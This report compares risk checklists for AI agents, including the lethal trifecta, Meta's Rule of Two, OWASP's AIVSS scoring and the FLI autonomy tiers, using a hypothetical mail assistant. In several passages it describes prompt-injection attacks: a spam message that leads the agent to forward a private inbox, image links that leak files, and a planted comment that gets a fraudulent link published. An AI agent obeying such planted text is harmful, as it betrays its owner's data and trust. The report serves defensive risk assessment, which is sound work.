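# When simple checklists for AI agent risk work and when they mislead

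## What is a checklist for AI agent risk, and what is it meant to decide?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps, with some freedom to act without human approval. The tools might let it read a mailbox, search the web, run code or book a flight. The abilities that make an agent useful also let it do damage, so anyone who deploys one has to decide how much freedom to give it, usually before seeing it fail. Developers and security teams often use a checklist for this. In this report, a checklist is a short, fixed set of questions about an agent, and the answers determine how a team may deploy it or how closely the team reviews it. Typical questions are whether the agent can see private data, whether it reads text that strangers wrote, and whether it can send messages or change things without asking.

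### How an outsider takes over an agent

Most of these questions are about one kind of attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates it with a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail from any sender, reads older mail for context, and sends replies on its owner's behalf. An attacker sends the owner a spam message containing a sentence that tells the assistant to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. When Email-Bot reads the message to summarise it, it treats the sentence as an order and uses its own email tool to carry it out. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the owner's computer.

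This is prompt injection, in which text planted in what an agent reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (the small units of text it processes) and cannot reliably tell which of them came from its operator. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted material. Models also behave differently from one run to the next, so a planted instruction that fails once may work later, and no developer can test every wording an attacker might choose.

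### The decision at the end of the list

A team can use a checklist to decide whether to allow an agent to run, allow it on condition that a person approves certain actions, send it to a full review, or refuse it.

Human approval is the usual compromise. Email-Bot could draft replies and wait for its owner to check each one, which would stop the stolen mail from leaving. Meta requires this kind of supervision, or another reliable check, for an agent that combines all the properties on its list. But the owner's attention is limited, and Meta itself mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval as common but not always advisable, at a time when companies expect to deploy thousands of agents.

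A full review takes much more work than a checklist. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers a framework for full reviews, with a long register of risks, each scored out of five for impact and for likelihood. In its worked example of a web research agent, the risk of producing offensive content scores four on both scales, while the risk of reproducing copyrighted text scores three for impact and two for likelihood. Someone has to justify each score. An organisation with hundreds of agents may not be able to do this for all of them, but it can use a short checklist to pick out the ones that get a full review. Deciding whether an agent needs a full review is easier than estimating how dangerous it is.

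### Lists that remind and lists that classify

The word "checklist" brings to mind pilots and surgeons, whose lists mostly remind people to complete steps rather than help them make a decision. *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (Scriven, 2000) sorts checklists by function. At the simple end is the laundry list, which is useful only as a memory aid. The surgical checklist that Atul Gawande championed in *The Checklist Manifesto* works in a similar way. According to Inside Higher Ed, it reduces the demands on memory and makes sure that staff follow sound procedures, such as the steps for changing a central line. If an item on a list like this is still open, someone completes it.

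Scriven uses the term "diagnostic checklist" for a list that helps people decide how to classify something. Taxonomists use such lists to identify specimens, and mechanics use them to find engine faults. The AI agent checklists discussed here are diagnostic. Some checklists also guide people through steps. A pilot working through the preflight list carries out steps while gathering evidence that the plane is fit to fly. But the two functions need different evidence. Fewer infections after surgery show that reminding people of known good steps helps, but they are not evidence that three properties of an agent can distinguish agents that will leak data from those that won't.

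Scriven also distinguishes criteria of merit from indicators, using wristwatches as an example. Accuracy and a dial that is readable in the dark are criteria of merit because they are part of what it means to be a good watch. The name Rolex on the dial is only an indicator. It is quicker to check, but it is useful only to the extent that it correlates with the criteria, and Scriven thinks the correlation is not very close. The properties on an agent checklist are also indicators. Access to private data harms nobody by itself, so it belongs on the list only if agents that have it do more harm than agents that lack it.

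### Cues, outcomes and a table of counts

Psychologists call such an indicator a cue, meaning an observable property that people use to judge something they cannot observe directly. The idea goes back to Egon Brunswik, who studied how organisms infer distant facts from the signals available to them. The outcome is what the cues are meant to predict, and for AI agents it needs careful definition.

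A checklist meant to predict "a data leak within a year" needs a definition of a leak. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found no settled way of classifying leaks and built its own, with five categories. In one, the agent fails to recognise that a credential is sensitive; in another, it handles the data knowingly but sends it to the wrong audience. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) separates deliberate theft, often by prompt injection, from unintended exposure, where an agent copies something confidential into a log without any attacker involved. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, also has a separate category for failures of the agent's own judgment, such as stretching an authorisation too far or overlooking that an action is irreversible. A checklist about injection may predict theft well but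 be poor at predicting leaks caused by the agent's own mistakes. Two teams using the same checklist could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it works because they count different things as leaks.

Once the outcome is defined, a table of four counts is enough to describe how well a checklist performs. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 agents for a year and compares the checklist's predictions with what happened.

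| | Leaked data | Did not leak data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist flagged the agent | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Checklist passed the agent | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all agents that cause the harm, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous agents that the rule flags. *FFTrees* (Phillips, Neth and colleagues, 2017), which introduces software for building simple decision rules, defines it as hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. Here that is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless agents that the rule lets pass, calculated as correct rejections divided by the sum of correct rejections and false alarms. Here that is 882 out of 980, or 90 percent.

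Those figures are respectable, but only 16 of the 114 flagged agents, about one in seven, leaked anything, because there are so many harmless agents that even the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the dangerous ones. People tend to overlook this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In a city where 15 percent of cabs are blue, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80 percent. Kahneman and Tversky counted 41 percent as the correct answer, although some philosophers dispute that the problem as posed has a single right answer. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, reports that students and doctors reason much better about such problems when they see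 plain counts instead of percentages, which is a good reason to draw up the table.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for it. The checklist above classified 898 of the 1,000 agents correctly. A rule that passed every agent would have classified 980 correctly but caught no leaks.

### Three shapes of simple rule

A set of questions becomes a rule only when someone specifies how to combine the answers, and there are three common ways to do this.

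An all-of rule flags an agent only when the agent has every listed property. Willison's "lethal trifecta" and Meta's Rule of Two are both all-of rules, so an agent with two of the three properties passes.

Tallying means counting the cues that point to danger, all weighted equally, and comparing the count with a cutoff. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) gives the general rule that a case belongs to the category if at least *k* of *n* yes-or-no cues are positive. Its example is the historian Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", which predicts that the party in power will win if at least eight of thirteen true-or-false statements about it are true. A growing economy counts as much as an absence of scandal. The all-of rule is the special case in which *k* equals *n*. When *k* is one, a single worrying answer is enough. Lowering the cutoff can only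 add to the agents that the rule flags, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise.

A fast-and-frugal tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which every question can end the decision. Phillips and colleagues show one for heart disease. If a scan of the blood flow to the heart is abnormal, the patient is high-risk and the questions end. If the scan is normal, a patient with any of three listed types of chest pain is low-risk. For the remaining patients, the last question is whether an X-ray technique has coloured any major vessels. If it has, they are high-risk, and otherwise they are low-risk. No count with equal weights could reproduce this tree, because an abnormal scan alone makes a patient high-risk, but a positive vessel result alone does not.

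Anyone who writes a checklist for agents makes an important choice, knowingly or not, about whether its early exits lead to an alarm or a pass. Wang and colleagues describe a tree that models how magistrates in London decide on bail. In the model, they grant it only if none of three cues is negative, so one bad sign is enough for a curfew or jail. An all-of rule for agents leans the opposite way, since one reassuring answer is enough for a pass. Three questions in a fixed order allow four arrangements of exits, and Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, other things equal, a tree raises the alarm more readily the earlier its alarm exits come. A tree with early alarm exits suits a task in which a miss is worse than a false alarm.

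### Why people disagree about simple rules

All three forms of checklist ignore how much private data an agent can see and how hard an attacker would have to work to reach it. Researchers who study decision-making have long disagreed about whether ignoring such information is an acceptable simplification, a mistake, or even an advantage.

The defence of simple rules begins with Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s proposed replacing economic theory's perfectly informed chooser with one who has the knowledge and computing power of real organisms. This chooser takes the first option that is good enough. Simon's early work treated this as second-best, something people do because they are unable to do better. Gigerenzer goes further, arguing that a rule that ignores information can sometimes predict better than one that uses it all. He limits this claim to uncertainty, where the possible outcomes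 and their probabilities are not all known, as in planning a picnic. Under risk, where they are all known, as in a lottery, he accepts that a simple rule saves effort but loses accuracy.

*Re-thinking Decision-Making in Cybersecurity* (Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to computer security. It regards the field as a clear case of uncertainty, because attackers watch the defences and change tactics almost weekly. If this is right, nobody knows enough to justify a likelihood score as precise as two out of five for an attack that has not yet been devised.

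The opposing camp draws on Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments made mental shortcuts well known as a source of systematic error. Schaltegger and colleagues report, with some regret, that most writers on cybersecurity have adopted this view and blame shortcuts when employees fall for fraudulent emails. That criticism applies only partly to checklists, because a written rule that a team has discussed and can revise differs from a hurried guess about an email.

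What a rule leaves out is a more serious worry. Scriven warns that if a list of criteria lacks a crucial item, something can score well on it and still be quite inferior. A count also hides which properties produced it. An agent that scores one out of three sounds safe, but the one property it has might be unsupervised control of a payment system. There is also a theoretical argument for using all available information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle, named after the statistician I. J. Good, that a decision-maker can expect never to be worse off for receiving free information. The same entry lists exceptions, including situations where several parties act strategically, as an attacker and a defender do. The principle therefore does not settle the matter for AI agents, but it does put some burden on anyone who proposes to ignore a known fact.

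A checklist can also be less simple than it looks. According to the encyclopedia, someone has to find out which cue is best before a rule can use it first. A three-question checklist takes a minute to fill in, but someone first had to work out which three questions to ask.

### Ecological rationality

Neither camp has to be right in general. Ecological rationality is the view that how good a decision rule is depends on the structure of the environment in which people use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bird that picks insects off leaves. Where most insects sit on plants, it will eat better than a bird that hunts in flight, but where the insects fly, it will go hungry. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's capacities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other, because explaining the behaviour requires looking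 at both.

A checklist's environment includes the mix of agents a company runs, how their properties overlap, the base rate of harm, and the habits of attackers. A rule that sorts a bank's customer-service agents well might do badly on a laboratory's coding agents. Gigerenzer insists that nobody can call a rule ecologically rational before defining the goal, including the balance between hits and false alarms. Once the goal is defined, how well a simple rule works is an empirical question that can't be answered in advance, according to *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011).

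The strongest results in the research behind this idea concern rules for comparing two things, such as judging which of two cities is larger, whereas a checklist has to classify one agent at a time. Fast-and-frugal trees do classify, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions that favour them are less well understood, and that researchers have not agreed on a standard model to test them against.

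## Which counting rules are in use, and how do they score the same agent?

At least five ready-made checklists exist for AI agents. All of them involve counting, but they differ in what an assessor counts and how high the count must be to trigger a response. To show how much these differences matter, this section applies all five to two versions of Email-Bot, the hypothetical mail assistant from the previous section. One version sends replies by itself, while the other drafts them and waits for its owner to approve each message. The two versions are otherwise identical.

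### The lethal trifecta

Willison published the lethal trifecta in June 2025. An agent has it when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data. Willison considers it easy to steal data from such an agent.

The conditions are broader than they sound. Untrusted content means any text or image that an attacker controls and that could reach the model. An inbox qualifies because anyone can write to it. External communication includes any web request, even one that only loads a picture, and any link that a user might click. A single tool can satisfy all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could let an agent read public bug reports written by strangers, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing what it found there.

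The third condition, external communication, is the hardest to judge because an agent's messages to its own user can still leak data to outsiders. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send mail to its user's inbox without approval. The messages could contain images stored on outside servers, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could pass an attacker a working download link to the user's files. A version of Email-Bot that could write only to its owner might fail in the same way.

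Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions, usually the outgoing channel, because restricting it reduces the agent's usefulness least. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Planted instructions can still reach the model, and OpenAI acknowledges that they could distort an answer. Willison rejects a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks as a substitute, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

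Email-Bot meets all three conditions if it sends mail freely. The supervised version is harder to score because it can send mail only after its owner clicks a button, and the trifecta has no exception for human approval. The click removes the third condition only if the owner reads the draft.

### The Rule of Two and its ancestor

Meta published its Rule of Two at the end of October 2025, crediting both Willison's trifecta and an older rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the browser rule to 2019. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to pick no more than two of these three: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language, and high privilege. In an unsafe language, such as C or C++, a programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines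 all three.

A record of past failures supported this choice of properties. Chromium cites a Microsoft finding that about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year involve memory safety. In March 2019, all but about 5 of the 130 critical bugs on Chromium's own public list were obviously memory corruption. The rule still has exceptions for two well-tested components, and the project admits that some existing code breaks it. For instance, the networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles untrustworthy data and by default does not run in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do).

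Meta's version says that an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by overwriting a file or making a booking. Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta cites no count of agent failures comparable to Chromium's bug list, which leaves open whether these properties predict harm.

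The agent rule is also only loosely analogous to the browser rule, despite the shared name. A Chromium programmer can rewrite a component in a safe language and keep the other two properties. In an agent, the closest thing to an unsafe language is the language model, which cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and developers have no safe model to replace it with. On this reading, every agent already has one of Chromium's three properties, so a strict version of the rule would allow it either untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. Meta instead divides privilege into two properties, B and C, and lets an agent combine either one with untrusted input.

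The limit applies to a session, which ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window (the text the model can read). An agent may browse the web in one session and handle confidential files in the next. Meta also allows a change within a session. An agent can start with A and C, reading websites, and then make a one-way switch to internal systems if it loses the ability to communicate. The rule is meant to prevent any attack from completing the chain from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect.

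Meta describes three designs for Email-Bot that pass. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without sensitive data, which removes B. Or it could keep access to strangers' mail and the private inbox but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which Meta treats as removing C. Email-Bot, which fails the rule when it sends freely, therefore passes if its owner approves each message.

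The assistant in that last design still sends mail, so it still has the property. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant likewise searches the web, knows the user's private details and makes bookings. Meta classes it as having only A and B because a person confirms every booking and the agent cannot visit web addresses it has constructed itself. A "no" to one of the three questions can therefore mean that the agent has the property, but under a control that the person answering trusts.

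Meta acknowledges that the rule was not designed to catch an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges, the spread of spam, or the help that an agent might give an attacker. The rule also leaves out milder results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta calls it a supplement to established principles like least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, including background processes where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

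### Willison's objection to the "safe" pairs

The original diagram for the Rule of Two showed three overlapping circles, with the centre marked "danger" and the areas where only two circles overlapped marked "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule on 2 November, mainly because it covers more than the trifecta. The trifecta is about stolen data, while the rule also covers agents that can change state, which can delete, buy or break things.

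Willison then added a note objecting to one of the pairs, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. For example, if such an agent reads public comments and updates a company's website, an instruction planted in a comment could make it publish a fraudulent link. Willison saw that the obvious fix, an exception for this pair, would make the rule less simple.

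Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but not with systems "that matter" for its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production (the live systems a business depends on). By this reading, the company website is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties and the rule flags it.

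The reply answers the counterexample and fits the published wording of B, but it makes the rule depend mostly on what counts as "sensitive". The pair is acceptable because anything worth damaging is sensitive by definition, so an assessor has to decide what is worth damaging before counting. A team that takes B to mean "personal data", as a hurried reader might, will approve the agents Willison was worried about.

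In response, Meta changed the label on the diagram's overlaps from "safe" to "lower risk". The new label is more accurate, but the rule still allows an agent with that pair to run.

### AIVSS, a count inside a formula

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a more elaborate system called the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS scores each flaw in a particular agent from 0 to 10.

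The calculation starts from CVSS, the software industry's standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of a technical flaw. OWASP's argument is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent. A weakness that exposes a database is bad enough in a passive reporting tool. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor, it is catastrophic. An assessor therefore adds an uplift, the Agentic AI Risk Score or AARS:

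AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the scores of ten properties, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because people can write prompt injections in ordinary language, which makes it easy to turn a demonstration into an attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns a band: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

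Here is one plausible way to score Email-Bot under OWASP's rubric.

| Factor | A full point means that the agent... | Sends freely | Owner approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in live systems without a human co-signing | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Tools | has broad tools with high authority | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | makes its own decisions from broad signals in its environment | 0.5 | 0.5 |
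| Non-determinism | varies widely, with weak guardrails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | can take on different roles or cross between accounts | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | works in a complex network of agents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | can alter its tools, control flow or code | 0.0 | 0.0 |
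| **Factor sum** | | **4.5** | **3.5** |

Another assessor could easily differ by a point. Suppose also that the flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1.00. For the version that sends freely, the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.746. Adding this to 6.0 gives 7.746, which rounds to 7.7 and is rated High. For the supervised version, the uplift is 4 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 1.358, which gives a score of 7.4, also rated High.

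The term (10 − CVSS) keeps the score from exceeding 10, but it also makes the agent's properties count for less as the flaw becomes more severe. The next table keeps Email-Bot's factors fixed and varies the flaw.

| CVSS of the flaw | Uplift when sending freely | Score when sending freely | Score with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 6.0 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 9.3 |

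OWASP's worked examples show the same effect. Three of them have a factor sum of 7.5. A deepfake attack starts from a CVSS of 7.4 and gains 1.9 points, a manipulated water-treatment agent starts from 6.9 and gains 2.3, and a company's public-relations agent with a poisoned database starts from 5.8 and gains 3.1. A central agent that directs other agents has a higher factor sum, 9.5, but gains less than 0.6 points because it starts from 9.4.

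Approval lowers Email-Bot's score by 0.8 points at the top of the table and by 0.1 at the bottom, and the band stays the same in every row. The band would change only if the flaw's severity put the agent near a boundary. For example, with a CVSS between 4.6 and 5.3, approval would take Email-Bot from High to Medium. With a CVSS of 6.0, the factor sum would have to fall to 2.0 or lower to reach Medium, so the team would have to restrict several other things too.

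The mitigation factor has a much larger effect because it multiplies the whole score. Strong mitigation caps the result at 6.7, which is Medium, however severe the flaw and however much freedom the agent has. The result can therefore fall below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes CVSS as a floor. The factor also gives assessors some latitude. An assessor who recorded the owner's approval as a partial mitigation and left the autonomy factor unchanged would score Email-Bot 6.4, which is Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

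OWASP also warns against reading too much into the decimals. The scores are ordinal, so they give an order, but the gap between 5 and 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. OWASP advises assessors not to average scores and to treat two scores in the same band as equivalent, so 7.7 and 7.4 are the same result. The warning is sensible, but the formula itself adds up factor scores, which treats half a point for memory as equal to half a point for tools, and OWASP offers no evidence that they are equal.

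One of OWASP's recommendations still holds despite these doubts. If the uplift is larger than the CVSS score, most of the danger comes from how the agent is set up, so the team should restrict the agent before patching the flaw.

### The Agentic Impact Level, a count inside a table

OWASP is also working with partners on a version without arithmetic, in which an assessor looks up the answer in a decision table. The CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, a US organisation that coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, hosts a draft. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* sorts agents into copilots, specialists and prime movers on the basis of three inputs, each with three levels:

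- execution power: constrained, capable or high leverage;
- environment and adaptation: isolated, connected or pervasive;
- predictability and influence: verifiable, uncertain or opaque.

The table lists a result for each of the 27 combinations of three inputs at three levels. Seven combinations produce a prime mover, and they are the only ones with at least two inputs at the top level. The table is therefore equivalent to counting the top-level inputs, with a cutoff of two out of three.

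Counting top levels can give a different result from adding up points. If the levels were worth 0, 1 and 2 points, a constrained, pervasive and opaque agent would score four, and so would a capable, connected and opaque one. But the table classifies the constrained agent as a prime mover and the capable agent as a specialist. The two methods agree at the lower end, because the four copilot rows are exactly those with at most one point. The remaining 16 rows are all specialist rows.

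The constrained prime mover is also odd because CERT/CC defines a prime mover as an agent with broad autonomy that can orchestrate other systems, modify its own logic and interact with critical infrastructure. An agent with low execution power hardly fits that definition. It gets the label because its other two inputs are at their highest level, and the table has no rule that makes low execution power decisive.

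Email-Bot seems best described as connected and uncertain. Its execution power is high leverage or capable when it sends mail freely, and arguably constrained when its owner approves each message. All three combinations give "specialist" in the tables, so requiring approval doesn't change the level. CERT/CC recommends the tables but also allows an assessor to choose the level directly from the definitions. A copilot is defined as an assistant under heavy constraints that requires human oversight and has no right to execute code. The supervised Email-Bot fits that description quite well, so an assessor using the definitions could call it a copilot even though the tables make it a specialist.

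CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a companion page whose introduction is still a placeholder, combines the impact level with two other inputs to determine what to do about a flaw. These are whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and its systemic impact, which depends on how important the affected systems are. For a specialist with a flaw that attackers know how to exploit, the result is "scheduled" if a compromise would reach only one user's data, and the more urgent "out-of-cycle" if it would disrupt a major business function. An assessor would therefore treat Email-Bot differently in a private mailbox and in the inbox that takes a company's orders. The trifecta and the Rule of Two do not distinguish between these two cases once the data counts as private.

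### Tiers of autonomy, generality and intelligence

The remaining rule comes from the debate about whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It counts autonomy, generality and intelligence. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a 2025 essay, describes systems with only one of these properties as the least problematic, such as a bidding program that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and the essay argues that society should not build systems with all three. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Acknowledgements*, describes the essay as a personal view compatible with the position of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology.

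The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes five tiers of regulation based on the count.

| Tier | Trigger | Main requirement before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three properties is strong | None |
| 1 | One is strong | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two are strong | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
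| 3 | All three are strong | Certified formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | Computing power exceeds a fixed limit | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the limit |

Tier 4 does not depend on the count. A system reaches it if it uses more than 10^27 computing operations in training, or more than 10^20 per second when running. The proposal is also slightly more permissive than the essay, because a developer could deploy a system with all three properties after proving that it is controllable.

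The definitions of "strong" are fairly demanding. Strong autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. In its February 2025 proposal, the institute counted OpenAI's o3 as strong in generality and intelligence and put it in Tier 2.

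If Email-Bot runs on a model at least as capable as o3, it starts with two strong properties. Letting it handle mail without supervision arguably adds autonomy and puts it in Tier 3, the same tier as hypothetical machines that could replace humanity. Requiring approval lowers it to Tier 2. An assessor could object that a mail assistant is a narrow product, however general its model, and lower each result by one tier. The proposal doesn't settle this, because its examples are mostly whole AI systems, whereas a company deploying an agent usually gives someone else's model a narrow task.

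### Why the results differ

| Rule | Email-Bot sends freely | Owner approves each message |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | All three conditions present | Unclear |
| Rule of Two | Fails | Passes |
| AIVSS, with a CVSS of 6.0 | 7.7, High | 7.4, High |
| Agentic Impact Level | Specialist | Specialist |
| Tiers of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Tier 3, or 2 as a narrow product | Tier 2, or 1 as a narrow product |

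The sharpest disagreement is between the Rule of Two and AIVSS. The owner's approval changes one property in each. Email-Bot has just enough properties to fail the Rule of Two, so changing one makes it pass. In AIVSS, the approval affects autonomy, which is one of ten factors. At a CVSS of 6.0, changing that factor by a full point changes the final score by less than 0.4.

The two counting rules reflect different ideas of how harm happens. The Rule of Two treats a theft as a chain. Planted text must get in, the agent must reach the data, and the data must get out, so breaking any link stops the theft. AIVSS treats danger as the accumulation of several factors, none of them indispensable. The chain better describes the particular attack on Email-Bot. If the owner reliably stopped every suspicious message, the assistant could not mail out the inbox, and a score of 7.4 would greatly overstate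 that risk.

Owners may not reliably refuse dangerous actions, though. Willison reports an experiment by the AI developer Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent. In each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support a product that approves actions automatically, and people may pay more attention when checking an email to a stranger than when approving their twentieth command of the afternoon. Still, if approval stops only about one attack in seven, a small reduction in the score is more accurate than a change from fail to pass, although neither rule includes an estimate of how often people refuse.

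The rules also address different harms. The supervised Email-Bot might still put a fraudulent link in a summary that its owner trusts. OWASP describes a similar attack, in which a poisoned website makes a research agent include phishing links in its report. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer as one of the milder outcomes that its Rule of Two does not cover. The Future of Life Institute is mainly concerned with humanity losing control of AI, so its count leaves out private data. Disconnecting Email-Bot from the inbox would satisfy the Rule of Two but wouldn't change the bot's tier in the institute's count. Replacing its model with a much weaker one could lower that tier but wouldn't help the bot satisfy the Rule of Two.

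The rules can rank two agents in opposite orders. Suppose the owner of the supervised Email-Bot gives it long-term memory and connects it to a large network of other agents. Its factor sum rises from 3.5 to 5.0 and its AIVSS score from 7.4 to 7.9, above the 7.7 of the original, unsupervised assistant. But the expanded assistant still passes the Rule of Two, as long as a person checks everything that any of the agents sends or changes, and the unsupervised one still fails.

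## Can a rule that ignores information decide as well as a detailed model?

The rules applied to Email-Bot disagree partly because they weight its properties differently, and neither Meta nor OWASP offers data to support its weights. An obvious improvement would be to collect data on agents that did and did not cause harm and work out how much each property matters.

The usual tool for this is multiple linear regression, which multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results to get a prediction. It uses the weights that bring its predictions closest to the outcomes of past cases. Tallying is the same sum with every weight set to one. Regression can do worse than tallying on new cases, but not on the past cases that supplied its weights, because it would have used equal weights if those fit best.

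### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

Total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

A method fitted to different samples of past cases makes slightly different predictions each time. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the truth. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict from the available cues. A method with no bias can still predict badly, because its user has only one sample, and the predictions from that sample may be far from the average.

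Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the formula with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree to random samples of 30 days. A higher degree lets the curve bend more often, so the fit to the sampled days kept improving. Predictions for other days improved only up to degree 4 and then got worse. The more flexible curves were overfitting, which means they matched accidents of the sample, such as a few unusually warm days.

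They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a degree-3 curve, which let them measure bias and variance separately. A degree-2 curve can never match that pattern, however much data it gets. It still predicted better than a degree-10 curve, which can match the pattern but changes too much from sample to sample.

Tallying resembles the stiffer curve. Its equal weights are almost certainly wrong, which biases it. But they add no variance, because nobody estimates them from data and they are therefore the same for every sample.

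In an invented example of this trade-off, a company wants to predict how many more or fewer hours of clean-up work each agent will cause next year than the average agent. Access to private data adds 5 hours if the agent has it and subtracts 5 if it doesn't. Exposure to untrusted text adds or subtracts 4 hours in the same way, and the power to act adds or subtracts 3. Half the agents have each property, and the properties are independent. The rest is luck, with a standard deviation of 4 hours, so the noise variance is 4² = 16.

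The company doesn't know these three weights. Suppose it treats the properties as equal and gives each a weight of 4. The weights are wrong by 1, 0 and 1, so the squared bias is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The variance is zero, so the total error is 18.

Regression has no bias here, but in a balanced sample of 12 agents, each estimated weight has a variance of 16 ÷ 12, or about 1.33. Together, the three variances add 4 to the error, bringing the total to 20. In a typical sample, the company might calculate weights of 4, 5 and 4.4 instead of the true 5, 4 and 3. If the estimation errors follow a normal distribution, untrusted text will wrongly look more important than private data in about 27 samples out of 100.

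| Agents in the sample | Error of equal weights | Error of regression |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 20 |
| 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 96 | 18 | 16.5 |

Equal weights and regression tie with 24 agents, and regression is ahead with 96. The example slightly favors equal weights because it assumes someone already knew that the common weight should be about 4. If the company estimated that weight from the same data, the methods would tie with 16 agents. A team that only wants to rank its agents doesn't need to estimate the weight, since the ranking depends only on the count.

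The example also depends on the true weights being nearly equal. If they were 10, 1 and 1, the squared bias of equal weights would be 54 and their total error 70, while regression on 12 agents would still have an error of 20. The case for counting therefore depends largely on which environments have nearly equal weights, and the example doesn't establish that.

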